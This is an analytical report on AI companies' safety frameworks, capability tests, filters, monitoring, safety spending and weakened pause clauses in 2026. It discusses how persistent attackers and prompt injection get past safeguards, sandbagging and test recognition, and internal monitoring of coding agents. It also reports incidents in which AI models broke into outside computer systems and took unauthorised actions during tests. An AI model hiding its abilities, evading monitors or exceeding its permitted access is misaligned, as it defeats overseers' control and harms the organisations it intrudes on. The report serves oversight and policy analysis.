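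The assumption that risk falls in proportion to blocked misuse can also fail, because criminals can try again. If the safeguards have an independent 95% chance of blocking each attempt, a criminal who makes ten attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If one success is enough, the remaining risk is 0.8% instead of 0.1%. To stop 95% of criminals who each try ten times, the safeguards would have to block about 99.5% of attempts.

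Attackers can also get past safeguards by trying repeatedly. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. This overstates the risk in one respect, because a company that monitors its customers could ban someone after the first suspicious request. A good control indicator would therefore measure how far a persistent attacker gets against the whole system, including any bans.

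High levels of protection are also harder to demonstrate. If testers try 59 randomly chosen attacks and the safeguards block them all, the company can be 95% confident that the safeguards block at least 95% of such attacks. To be equally confident that they block at least 99%, it needs 299 attacks without a failure. Real attackers look for the weakest point instead of choosing at random, so even a perfect result would overstate the protection.

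Campos and colleagues admit that quantifying the link between capability and harm is still difficult. But even rough numbers are useful, because an outsider who thinks the 25% estimate is too low can say so and work out what difference it makes. That is impossible if the company has only announced that the risk is acceptable.

### Safety cases

A simple threshold works best when a model is clearly too weak to be dangerous. If it can't answer textbook questions about viruses, it's unlikely to be able to coach someone through making one. But if it can answer them, the test is too easy to show whether the model is dangerous.

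Karnofsky proposes backing up the easy tests with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. The model might pass this test and still be of little help to a real terrorist, who would not be working in a controlled setting. But no better test would be available, so Karnofsky thinks the company should arguably assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

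At that point the company needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arguments that a safety case can use: that the model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. A result below a capability threshold is a short form of the first argument. Once the model crosses the threshold, that argument fails and the company has to rely on the other two.

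A safety case for the hypothetical hacking model would have to show that the safeguards stop persistent attackers and not just single requests, that thieves can't copy the model, that staff would notice a new way around the filters and close it quickly, and that the experts' estimate of 2% isn't far too low. The company would give evidence for each claim, and a reviewer who found one of them weak could reject the whole case. This is much more demanding than reporting a score, but one good result is less likely to hide a gap elsewhere.

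Anthropic wrote something close to a safety case in May 2025. It could no longer show that its newest model posed a low risk of helping with weapons, so it added stronger safeguards and explained to its board and the public why it thought they met its standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the document, says that writing it gave the company a much better view of its biggest weaknesses. Later, when colleagues wanted to change a filter or exempt a customer from it, somebody would often point out that they'd have to explain the change in the next update. But Karnofsky thinks that because a safety case exists to show that a company has met a standard, its writers start from the conclusion. He prefers reports that state the level of risk, whatever it is.

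Safety cases are weakest for the risk that worries catastrophists most, which is that a model pursues a goal its makers never intended. A filter that stops criminals doesn't help much here, and the company would need positive evidence about how the model will behave. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a method that could give high assurance of this for large language models. A company that reached a threshold for this risk without such a method could not honestly write a safety case, and a strict commitment would require it to stop.

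### Why tests make unreliable triggers

Every later step in the commitment depends on the test that triggers it. If the hacking model can solve 63% of the tasks but solves only 45% when the company tests it, the commitment isn't triggered, and the company never checks whether its safeguards block enough misuse.

This can happen when testing is weak. A model may fail when a tester asks a plain question but succeed when someone words it better, trains the model a little further or gives it extra tools. Campos and colleagues want testers to put in as much effort as likely attackers would, and to repeat the tests after release, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. For example, a model that can read very long documents might learn from a user's files what it never learned in training. Tests can also overestimate a model's abilities if it has memorised the answers to similar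 tasks. But Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely.

Bengio and colleagues found that it is increasingly common for models to recognise tests, and extra testing effort may not help with such models. A skilled tester can usually draw out an ability from a model that is trying to perform well, but a model could also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The company could then learn very little from a low score. This weakens the argument from inability more than the argument from safeguards, because a filter on the model's outputs can still catch dangerous text from a model that hid its abilities in testing. However, the company has to install the filter first, and a strictly conditional commitment gives it no reason to do so until a test reveals a dangerous ability.

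The test may also give an unclear answer. Anthropic (2026) says that its models began passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Karnofsky says that in February 2026, nine months after introducing the stronger safeguards, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross.

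A company can act when it can't rule out danger, without waiting for proof. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did this in 2025 in response to biological weapons risks. The rule is sensible when the safeguard's cost is moderate. It is much harder to follow when the promised response is to stop development for months or years, because managers would have to explain to investors and a sceptical government that they had stopped over a danger they couldn't demonstrate.

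The prospect of an expensive response also puts pressure on the people who judge the test. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company's earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he was one of its advisers on the policy, so outsiders can't rely much on his assessment. A company most needs somebody else to judge the results when the commitment would cost it the most.

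Vague wording makes such pressure harder to resist. Suppose that novices complete 30% of the steps in a laboratory task with a model's help and 20% without it. Honest testers could disagree about whether this is "meaningful uplift", a phrase used in several safety frameworks, and the company would decide after seeing the result. Stelling and colleagues examined 12 companies' frameworks and found none that stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Karnofsky argued in 2024 that vague thresholds did little harm at the time, because the models failed easy tests and so were far from the threshold on almost any reading. That argument became much weaker once models began to pass those tests.

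Finally, a commitment covers only the dangers that somebody thought to list. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. Karnofsky accepts that the most important risks may be ones nobody has considered, but points out that many different threats call for the same safeguards. His argument is reasonable for protection against theft, which helps whatever the stolen model could do, but weaker for a filter trained to recognise questions about biological weapons.

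### Learning by doing or aviation's standards

Karnofsky's general answer to these criticisms is that early, imperfect rules improve with use. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky, 2024), he compares the first commitments to the basic version of a product that a technology company releases early to find its flaws. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on risk partly because they study a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core. Drug regulators look for effects they have defined in advance. AI could cause harm in many more ways, and the systems that would cause the worst harm don't exist yet, so nobody can study their accidents. AI risk management could take decades to reach the same maturity. He argues that if critics reject rough commitments, companies are more likely to have no risk management for now than to have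 rigorous risk management. He would rather critics asked how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

Those who want AI held to the standards of aviation or nuclear power reply that it can't rely on learning from accidents as older industries did. Stelling and colleagues note that this gradual learning is of little use if the first accident is irreversible. Campos and colleagues add that unless a company states how much risk it will tolerate, risk can keep rising from one model to the next as safeguards fall further behind. They also think that companies could do most of the work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date. Some of what they want needs no new science, such as putting one manager in charge of each risk and paying independent auditors to check the results, which companies in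 other industries have done for years.

Nuclear power may be the wrong model for AI companies. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that nuclear technology changes too slowly to teach them much. It recommends finance, where a firm can lose millions in seconds, and cybersecurity, where defenders always face an opponent. Environmental risk management is also relevant because pollution, like a weapon made with a model's help, mostly harms people outside the company responsible.

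Karnofsky is right that AI companies could not have started with a limit like aviation's one catastrophe per billion flight hours, because they had no comparable record to calculate it from. But his case for starting early applies to risk tolerances too. A company could publish a figure such as 0.1% and revise it publicly if it found that it couldn't measure the risk well. Outsiders would see that change, whereas they may not notice when a company relaxes its understanding of "severe".

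Karnofsky's experience has since made him more doubtful about commitments of this kind. Anthropic had based its promises for more dangerous models on what would keep the risk low, and some turned out to be far out of reach, such as protecting a model against theft by the best-resourced governments. He says this distorted the company's planning, and he now prefers targets that are ambitious but achievable. An aircraft maker, by contrast, can't sell an aircraft that fails to meet the safety limit, however ambitious its targets were. Karnofsky replies that if one AI company stopped, the others would not, and that a halt on unclear evidence would probably look like a false alarm.

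## What practices and spending does the middle position ask for?

To keep a conditional commitment, a company has to spend money on people and equipment to run tests, build filters and secure the model, rather than on a more capable product. Companies that take the middle position largely agree on what this work includes, although some do it much more thoroughly than others. They publish little about what it costs.

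The general strategy, which Bengio and colleagues call defence in depth, is to stack several imperfect safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. If three safeguards each stop 80% of misuse attempts and fail independently, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of attempts get past all three. But if the same trick defeats all of them, 20% get through, as with a single safeguard. A company therefore gains more from different kinds of safeguards, such as a software filter and a check on who the customer is, than from several similar filters.

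### Tests before release

Capability evaluations, the tests that trigger a conditional commitment, help a company discover a dangerous ability before its customers have it. A result strictly applies only to the version tested. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind said that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that the summary published with the model had not mentioned them. The changes may well have been harmless, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of them.

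No company in the index scored above a C+ for risk assessment. A supporter of laissez-faire might reasonably discount the grades, since the institute organised the petition against superintelligence and endorsing that petition is one of the index's 37 indicators. The survey answers are harder to dismiss because the companies wrote them.

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Developers can then train the model to resist the attacks that worked. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers' success rates had fallen slightly by late 2025, but one study that invited the public to try still collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. Adversarial testing is evidently much better at finding weaknesses than at showing that none are left.

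Outside testing guards against a company's blind spots and its temptation to judge itself leniently. The testers include nonprofits such as METR and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. How much they can find depends on their access. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside testers a version of Gemini without the filters relevant to their field, which lets them measure the model's own abilities. Two companies said the longest continuous access they gave any tester before release was more than two weeks, and neither chose the survey's option of more than three. That is enough time for many automated tests, but not for a long laboratory trial of whether a model helps novices.

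Companies also control much of what outside testers publish. OpenAI told the institute that testers need its approval to publish the results of pre-release tests, and Google DeepMind has the final say over what its own documents report. This control need not distort the findings. METR published its work on an OpenAI model and said the company's review had not changed its conclusions. Anthropic says that American and British government testers "materially improved the security of our systems". Only Anthropic can judge that claim, but it suggests that outsiders found problems the company's own staff had missed.

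Tests can do damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because another firm had misconfigured the test environment. The models were running without their cyber safeguards so that testers could see what they were capable of. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it means a hacking test needs strong containment of its own.

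### Filters, locks and limited release

Developers can begin protecting against misuse during training, by leaving dangerous material out of the data and by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. According to Bengio and colleagues, leaving material out may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. But training sets are so large that developers can't be sure of removing every dangerous document. Some dangerous knowledge, such as how to find flaws in software, is also worth a lot of money.

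If a model has dangerous knowledge anyway, a misuse filter can check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. In 2025, Anthropic said it exempts some users from its filters after checking that their organisation is legitimate and keeps its own systems secure. It said it also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked passwords or signs that somebody has found a way round the filters.

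A filter that reads one conversation at a time can miss an espionage campaign spread over many accounts. To detect the campaign, a company has to keep records and look for patterns, but many business customers want it to keep none of their data. Anthropic offers many of them "zero data retention" and admits that doing so for everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi lists problems with data retention on one of Anthropic's models among the reasons for a disappointing third quarter in 2026. If he is right, customers care enough about data retention terms that changing them can reduce sales.

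Protecting a model's weights, the parameters that determine how it behaves, guards against secret tampering and against theft, which would let someone run the model without its filters. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. The absence of a known theft is not very reassuring either, because a skilled thief would try to leave no trace.

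Developers of open-weight models give the weights away, so they have to rely on what they did in training. Bengio and colleagues think the available methods are immature. Other people can often undo attempts to make a finished model forget something, but the effects of filtering the original training data seem to last longer.

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a few partners before selling it widely, so that defenders have time to use a powerful tool before attackers get it. The risk became clear in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in almost every major operating system and browser. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June, but the American government ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds.

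### Models at work inside the company

Companies now use their own models to write code and run research, so a misbehaving model could sabotage the research or try to copy itself elsewhere. Monitoring guards against this. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its most capable models reviews everything its internal coding agents do, including their written reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that seem to go against a user's intentions or company policy.

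This did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. OpenAI had said that its monitoring covered "standard internal coding agent deployments", but the attackers were agents in a cybersecurity test, so the monitoring may not have covered them. Which agents a company monitors may matter as much as how well the monitor works.

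The institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable, but staff can use it for safety and security work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Two weeks is long enough to run more tests but probably too short to reveal a rare problem.

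Incident reporting is meant to keep one company's accident from being repeated at another, and to inform governments about what is going wrong. The incidents of 2026 came to light in different ways. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. The UK AI Security Institute reported a fourth case, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. Google disclosed in September, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Both Anthropic and Meta traced incidents to misconfigured test environments, a kind of mistake that prompt reports could help others avoid. But at least one company told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy of notifying outside authorities when tests show that a model is too dangerous to release.

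### Safety research

Safety research tries to make a model behave well, or at least to find out whether it does, while the other practices mostly contain the model or catch it misbehaving. Some researchers study the model's internal workings (interpretability), and others look for ways to supervise systems that are better than people at a task. Researchers often test their methods on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, because they then know what a good test should find.

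Of these practices, interpretability research bears most directly on loss of control, and its effect is the least certain. Anthropic says that evidence from interpretability now appears in all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. That shows the research has reached the people who decide on releases, but not how often it has changed their decisions. The index's expert panel gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety and called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". One complaint was that "detection is not prevention", because a company that finds a dangerous goal inside a model may still not know how to remove it.

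### Anthropic's roadmap

Most companies describe their safety work without saying when they will finish it. In February, Anthropic (2026) introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap with target dates, along with a new version of its safety framework. Williams and Freund report that the company accepts that missing the goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but there is no other penalty.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals that the company has finished, changed or dropped, so readers can compare each goal with its result. The table lists the main goals as they stood on 19 October.

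| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Complete on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Choose ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Study of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
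| Prototype to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Complete |
| Systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Declared complete on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records and AI monitoring of internal development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
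| Broad improvements in security | 1 July 2027 | Open |

On paper this is a good record, but the archive shows some of the shortfalls. Anthropic postponed the secure environment study by four and a half months to free staff for more urgent security work. When it declared the study broadly achieved, it said it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original goal.

Automated red-teaming was the goal with the clearest result. Anthropic had promised an automated method of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match or exceed the collective ability of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. It tested its system on the same 8 questions and 3 generations of filter as the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. Across the 24 combinations of question and filter, the system beat the best human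 submission 23 times and matched it once. The system took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

Anthropic set this goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. Its test was whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty findings, which leaves plenty of room for judgement. The announcement does not explain what counted as a win, although the company plans to publish more. The 24 combinations come from only 8 questions, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Still, a system no better than the best human would win about half the time, so 23 wins would be hard to explain by luck or a slightly generous judge. A bigger limitation is that the result measures the attacker, not the filters. A better attacker makes the public safer only if Anthropic fixes the weaknesses the attacker finds.

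The alignment goal ended less well. Anthropic kept Claude's constitution (its published account of how the model should behave) up to date and reported on how well its models followed it. But it admits that it tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which is a fair reason. Anthropic retired the goal without replacing it, so the roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment, the problem that worries catastrophists most.

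The timing of the security goal is also awkward. Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams "as soon as early 2027" and expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its broadest security goal is not due until July. Outsiders will struggle to check whether Anthropic has met that goal, because it requires a "strong majority" of the improvements on a list that Anthropic has partly redacted. The company's full-time employees, board and trustees can see the full list.

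### One third of the budget

The best-known proposal for how much effort companies should put into these practices came from Bengio, Hinton and other leading researchers in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper released in October 2023 and published in revised form in *Science* in May 2024. They asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They wanted spending on safety to be comparable with spending on making AI more capable, and did not derive the fraction from a calculation of what safety would cost. In the *Science* version, they estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

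The proposal would be expensive for a frontier company in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. A third of that is nearly $2 billion, not far below the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. Safety researchers might struggle to use so much computing power well, at least at first. But large-scale monitoring and automated red-teaming both need a lot of it, so the proposal is less far-fetched than it would be if safety research needed little computing.

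OpenAI made the most prominent promise of this kind. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. This was less than it sounded, because it didn't include computing power OpenAI secured later. If OpenAI's total over those four years came to ten times what it had secured by July 2023, the team would get 2% of it.

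The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Later that month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that its allocation had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI had not explained how it would calculate the 20%, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise while the team existed.

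No large American developer appears to publish the share of its budget or computing power that goes to safety. Tom's Hardware's breakdown of Anthropic's filing has no separate line for safety, and the company says it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. The only figure in the published answers is from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which reported "10+" people.

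### Staff moves and what counts as safety

Staff transfers show part of what the middle position requires. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August 2026 that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams stopped developing new features, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Researchers who normally worked on the main stage of model training also took on security and safeguards work.

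On 30 November, Amodei announced that more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, were moving to safety projects, Mathur reports. Dozens of technical staff had already moved, mostly from teams that train models or run them for users.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi. The engineers in the August announcement were about 2.8% of the company, and the 100 in November were about 1.9%. Adding the two could give a wrong total, because some of the August group may have returned to their old jobs, and it is unclear from the announcements whether the "dozens" in between overlap with either group. The percentages also understate what the company gave up, since senior engineers who train frontier models are hard to replace. The number of people already working on safety cannot be determined from these percentages.

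The transfers also don't show what the staff achieved. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) after the August announcement that companies needed to use the extra time for "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing".

The August and November announcements cover different kinds of work. The August one covered security, reliability and privacy. Reliability often means keeping a service running, and privacy means protecting customers' information. Both are worthwhile, but neither does much to prevent a pandemic. The November projects covered alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, which are closer to the purposes of a safety framework. Z.ai's figure is for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as filters, so it isn't comparable with a count of people studying how to control future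 systems.

The share of a company's staff who work on safety depends heavily on how safety work is defined. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 40 study alignment, 60 test models for dangerous abilities or build misuse filters, 150 work on security and 100 work on reliability. It could truthfully report that 4%, 10%, 25% or 35% of them work on safety, depending on how many of these groups it counts. If staff numbers stand in for budgets, the 35% figure would satisfy the one-third proposal without the company hiring or moving anybody.

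Some work also belongs in more than one category. Training a model on human ratings can teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and also makes it more pleasant to use. Anthropic's restricted clusters protect the public from thieves and the company's trade secrets from competitors. An AI company would pay for some of this even if it thought catastrophic risk was a myth, just as an online bank pays for security. The most informative figure would be the extra amount a company spends because of catastrophic risk, but even its own accountants might find that hard to work out. It would be much easier to publish staff and computing power separately for alignment, dangerous-capability testing, misuse prevention and security, which would at least let outsiders decide for themselves which categories to count.

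## How do the companies' written commitments differ, and how have they changed?

The companies' safety frameworks cover similar dangers, but they differ on what happens if a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. The most disputed changes have been to the pause clauses, which cover this situation. The Future of Life Institute says that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally.

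### Seven frameworks compared

The table compares the main terms. For Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, it lists the risks and levels in their 2025 frameworks, although Meta and xAI have since published fuller versions. The entries on risk officers are based on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed in December 2025.

| Company | Main risks | What triggers action | If safeguards are not ready | Who decides |
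|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Four capability thresholds | Must delay only in certain competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" capability | No release at High; safeguards during development at Critical | Company leaders, advised by a safety group |
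| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattack, automated research, manipulation, misalignment | Critical capability levels | Promise to pause, since weakened | Unclear who could overrule executives |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack; later also loss of control | "High" and "critical" risk | Promise to stop, since weakened | No dedicated risk officer |
| Microsoft | Weapons, cyberattack, advanced autonomy | High or critical risk | Pause development and release | A risk role, with little detail |
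| Amazon | Weapons, cyberattack, automated research | Critical capability thresholds | No release | No dedicated risk officer |
| xAI | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | Scores on chosen tests | No procedure linking thresholds to release | No dedicated risk officer |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the company's Critical level of cyber capability roughly as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached this level.

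OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. For a High model, it requires them only at release. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches one, and in April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in certain fields. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breach to the decision to release, so a model there might cross a threshold without any consequence.

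Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the work they are trusted with, and one concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic did restrict its Mythos model, so a missing threshold doesn't mean the company will ignore a danger, but it does leave outsiders without a written commitment to hold the company to.

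The companies also differ in who judges whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, but senior management can overrule it, a power the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, they need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. This check is useful because a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to argue that its competitors are worse.

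Several important developers have no comparable document. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not published a framework, and it told Mistral to publish a full one. It thinks Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. A company without a framework may still test its models and obey strict laws, but outsiders can't know in advance how it would respond to a dangerous test result.

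### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic's policy is unusual because it describes both what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

For some risks, Anthropic's own commitments differ little from its industry-wide standard. Once a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will keep safeguards at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025. It expects these safeguards to meet the standard continuously but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

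The difference is larger for new weapons. The threshold for these covers a model that could replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists and help a well-funded team design and use a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. Anthropic thinks the developer of such a model should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers couldn't reliably misuse or steal it. This would probably require security at roughly level 4, a demanding standard set by the American research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. These steps might meet the higher standard, but the company does not promise that they will.

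The threshold for automated research matters most, because Anthropic's promises to delay depend on it. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and use it 3 times as efficiently, so their effective computing power grows 9-fold. At double the speed, they would get two years' growth in one year, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

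In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that automation alone does not meet this second condition. If AI tools doubled the pace while other sources of progress slowed by half, overall progress would be unchanged and the model would not have crossed the threshold. In November, METR concluded that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast, which sounds close to the definition but may not measure the same thing. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

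### How much the documents commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, tried to measure how complete the frameworks were. They scored 12 companies on 65 criteria and published a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which includes who decides and who checks. Some criteria count for more than others.

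Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. These percentages measure how closely a company's document follows the method that Campos and colleagues adapted from older industries, not how safe the company's models are or how many of its promises it keeps. Several people worked on both papers, so they graded the companies against a standard they had helped to design. A critic who thinks AI needs a different kind of risk management would learn more from the individual scores than from the totals.

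Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion and calculated that a company adopting all of these practices would score 54%. Suppose one company scores 40% on auditing and 0% on thresholds, while another scores 0% and 40%. If the two criteria are weighted equally, each company averages 20%, but a company that adopted the better practice on each would score 40%. The 54% figure suggests that a typical company could triple its score using commitments that other companies have already made.

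Companies have the most room to improve in governance, where a company that copied all the best practices would score 75% but the median company scored 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and most of the others scored zero on that too. In risk analysis, a company that copied all the best practices would still score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers are still developing the methods that companies would need.

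Another common weakness is that many frameworks leave companies discretion over serious steps like pausing development, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Such wording can be honest when nobody knows what the next model will do. But a company that has promised to "consider" a pause can keep its promise without pausing.

Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and even that took judgement. A company might also do more or less than it writes down. The study predates the 2026 revisions, so its ranking may be out of date. Anthropic's new policy might lose points for its weaker pause clause but gain some for its Risk Reports, in which the company must explain every three to six months why it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks.

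### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers what companies do as well as what they write. In the fourth edition (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators. The evidence came from public documents up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. This edition did not include Microsoft or Amazon.

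| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades make some differences look larger or smaller than they are. On the American scale the institute uses, a B- starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, so Anthropic narrowly missed a B- and OpenAI a C+. A slightly more generous panel would have raised both grades without changing the companies' ranking.

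The panel may well have been strict. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share the concerns of the institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects broad agreement or an average of As and Fs.

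The index's ranking of the companies is more convincing than its absolute grades. Stelling and colleagues used a different method and also ranked Anthropic first. Both groups found vague thresholds, missing auditors and unclear authority to stop a release. Their shared outlook may explain some of this agreement, but readers can check the documents themselves for a named auditor.

### How the pause clauses changed

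Anthropic made the clearest change. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that has a separate appendix on competitors. As revised in July, the appendix requires a delay in two situations.

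In the first case, Anthropic has built or is about to build a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. It must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

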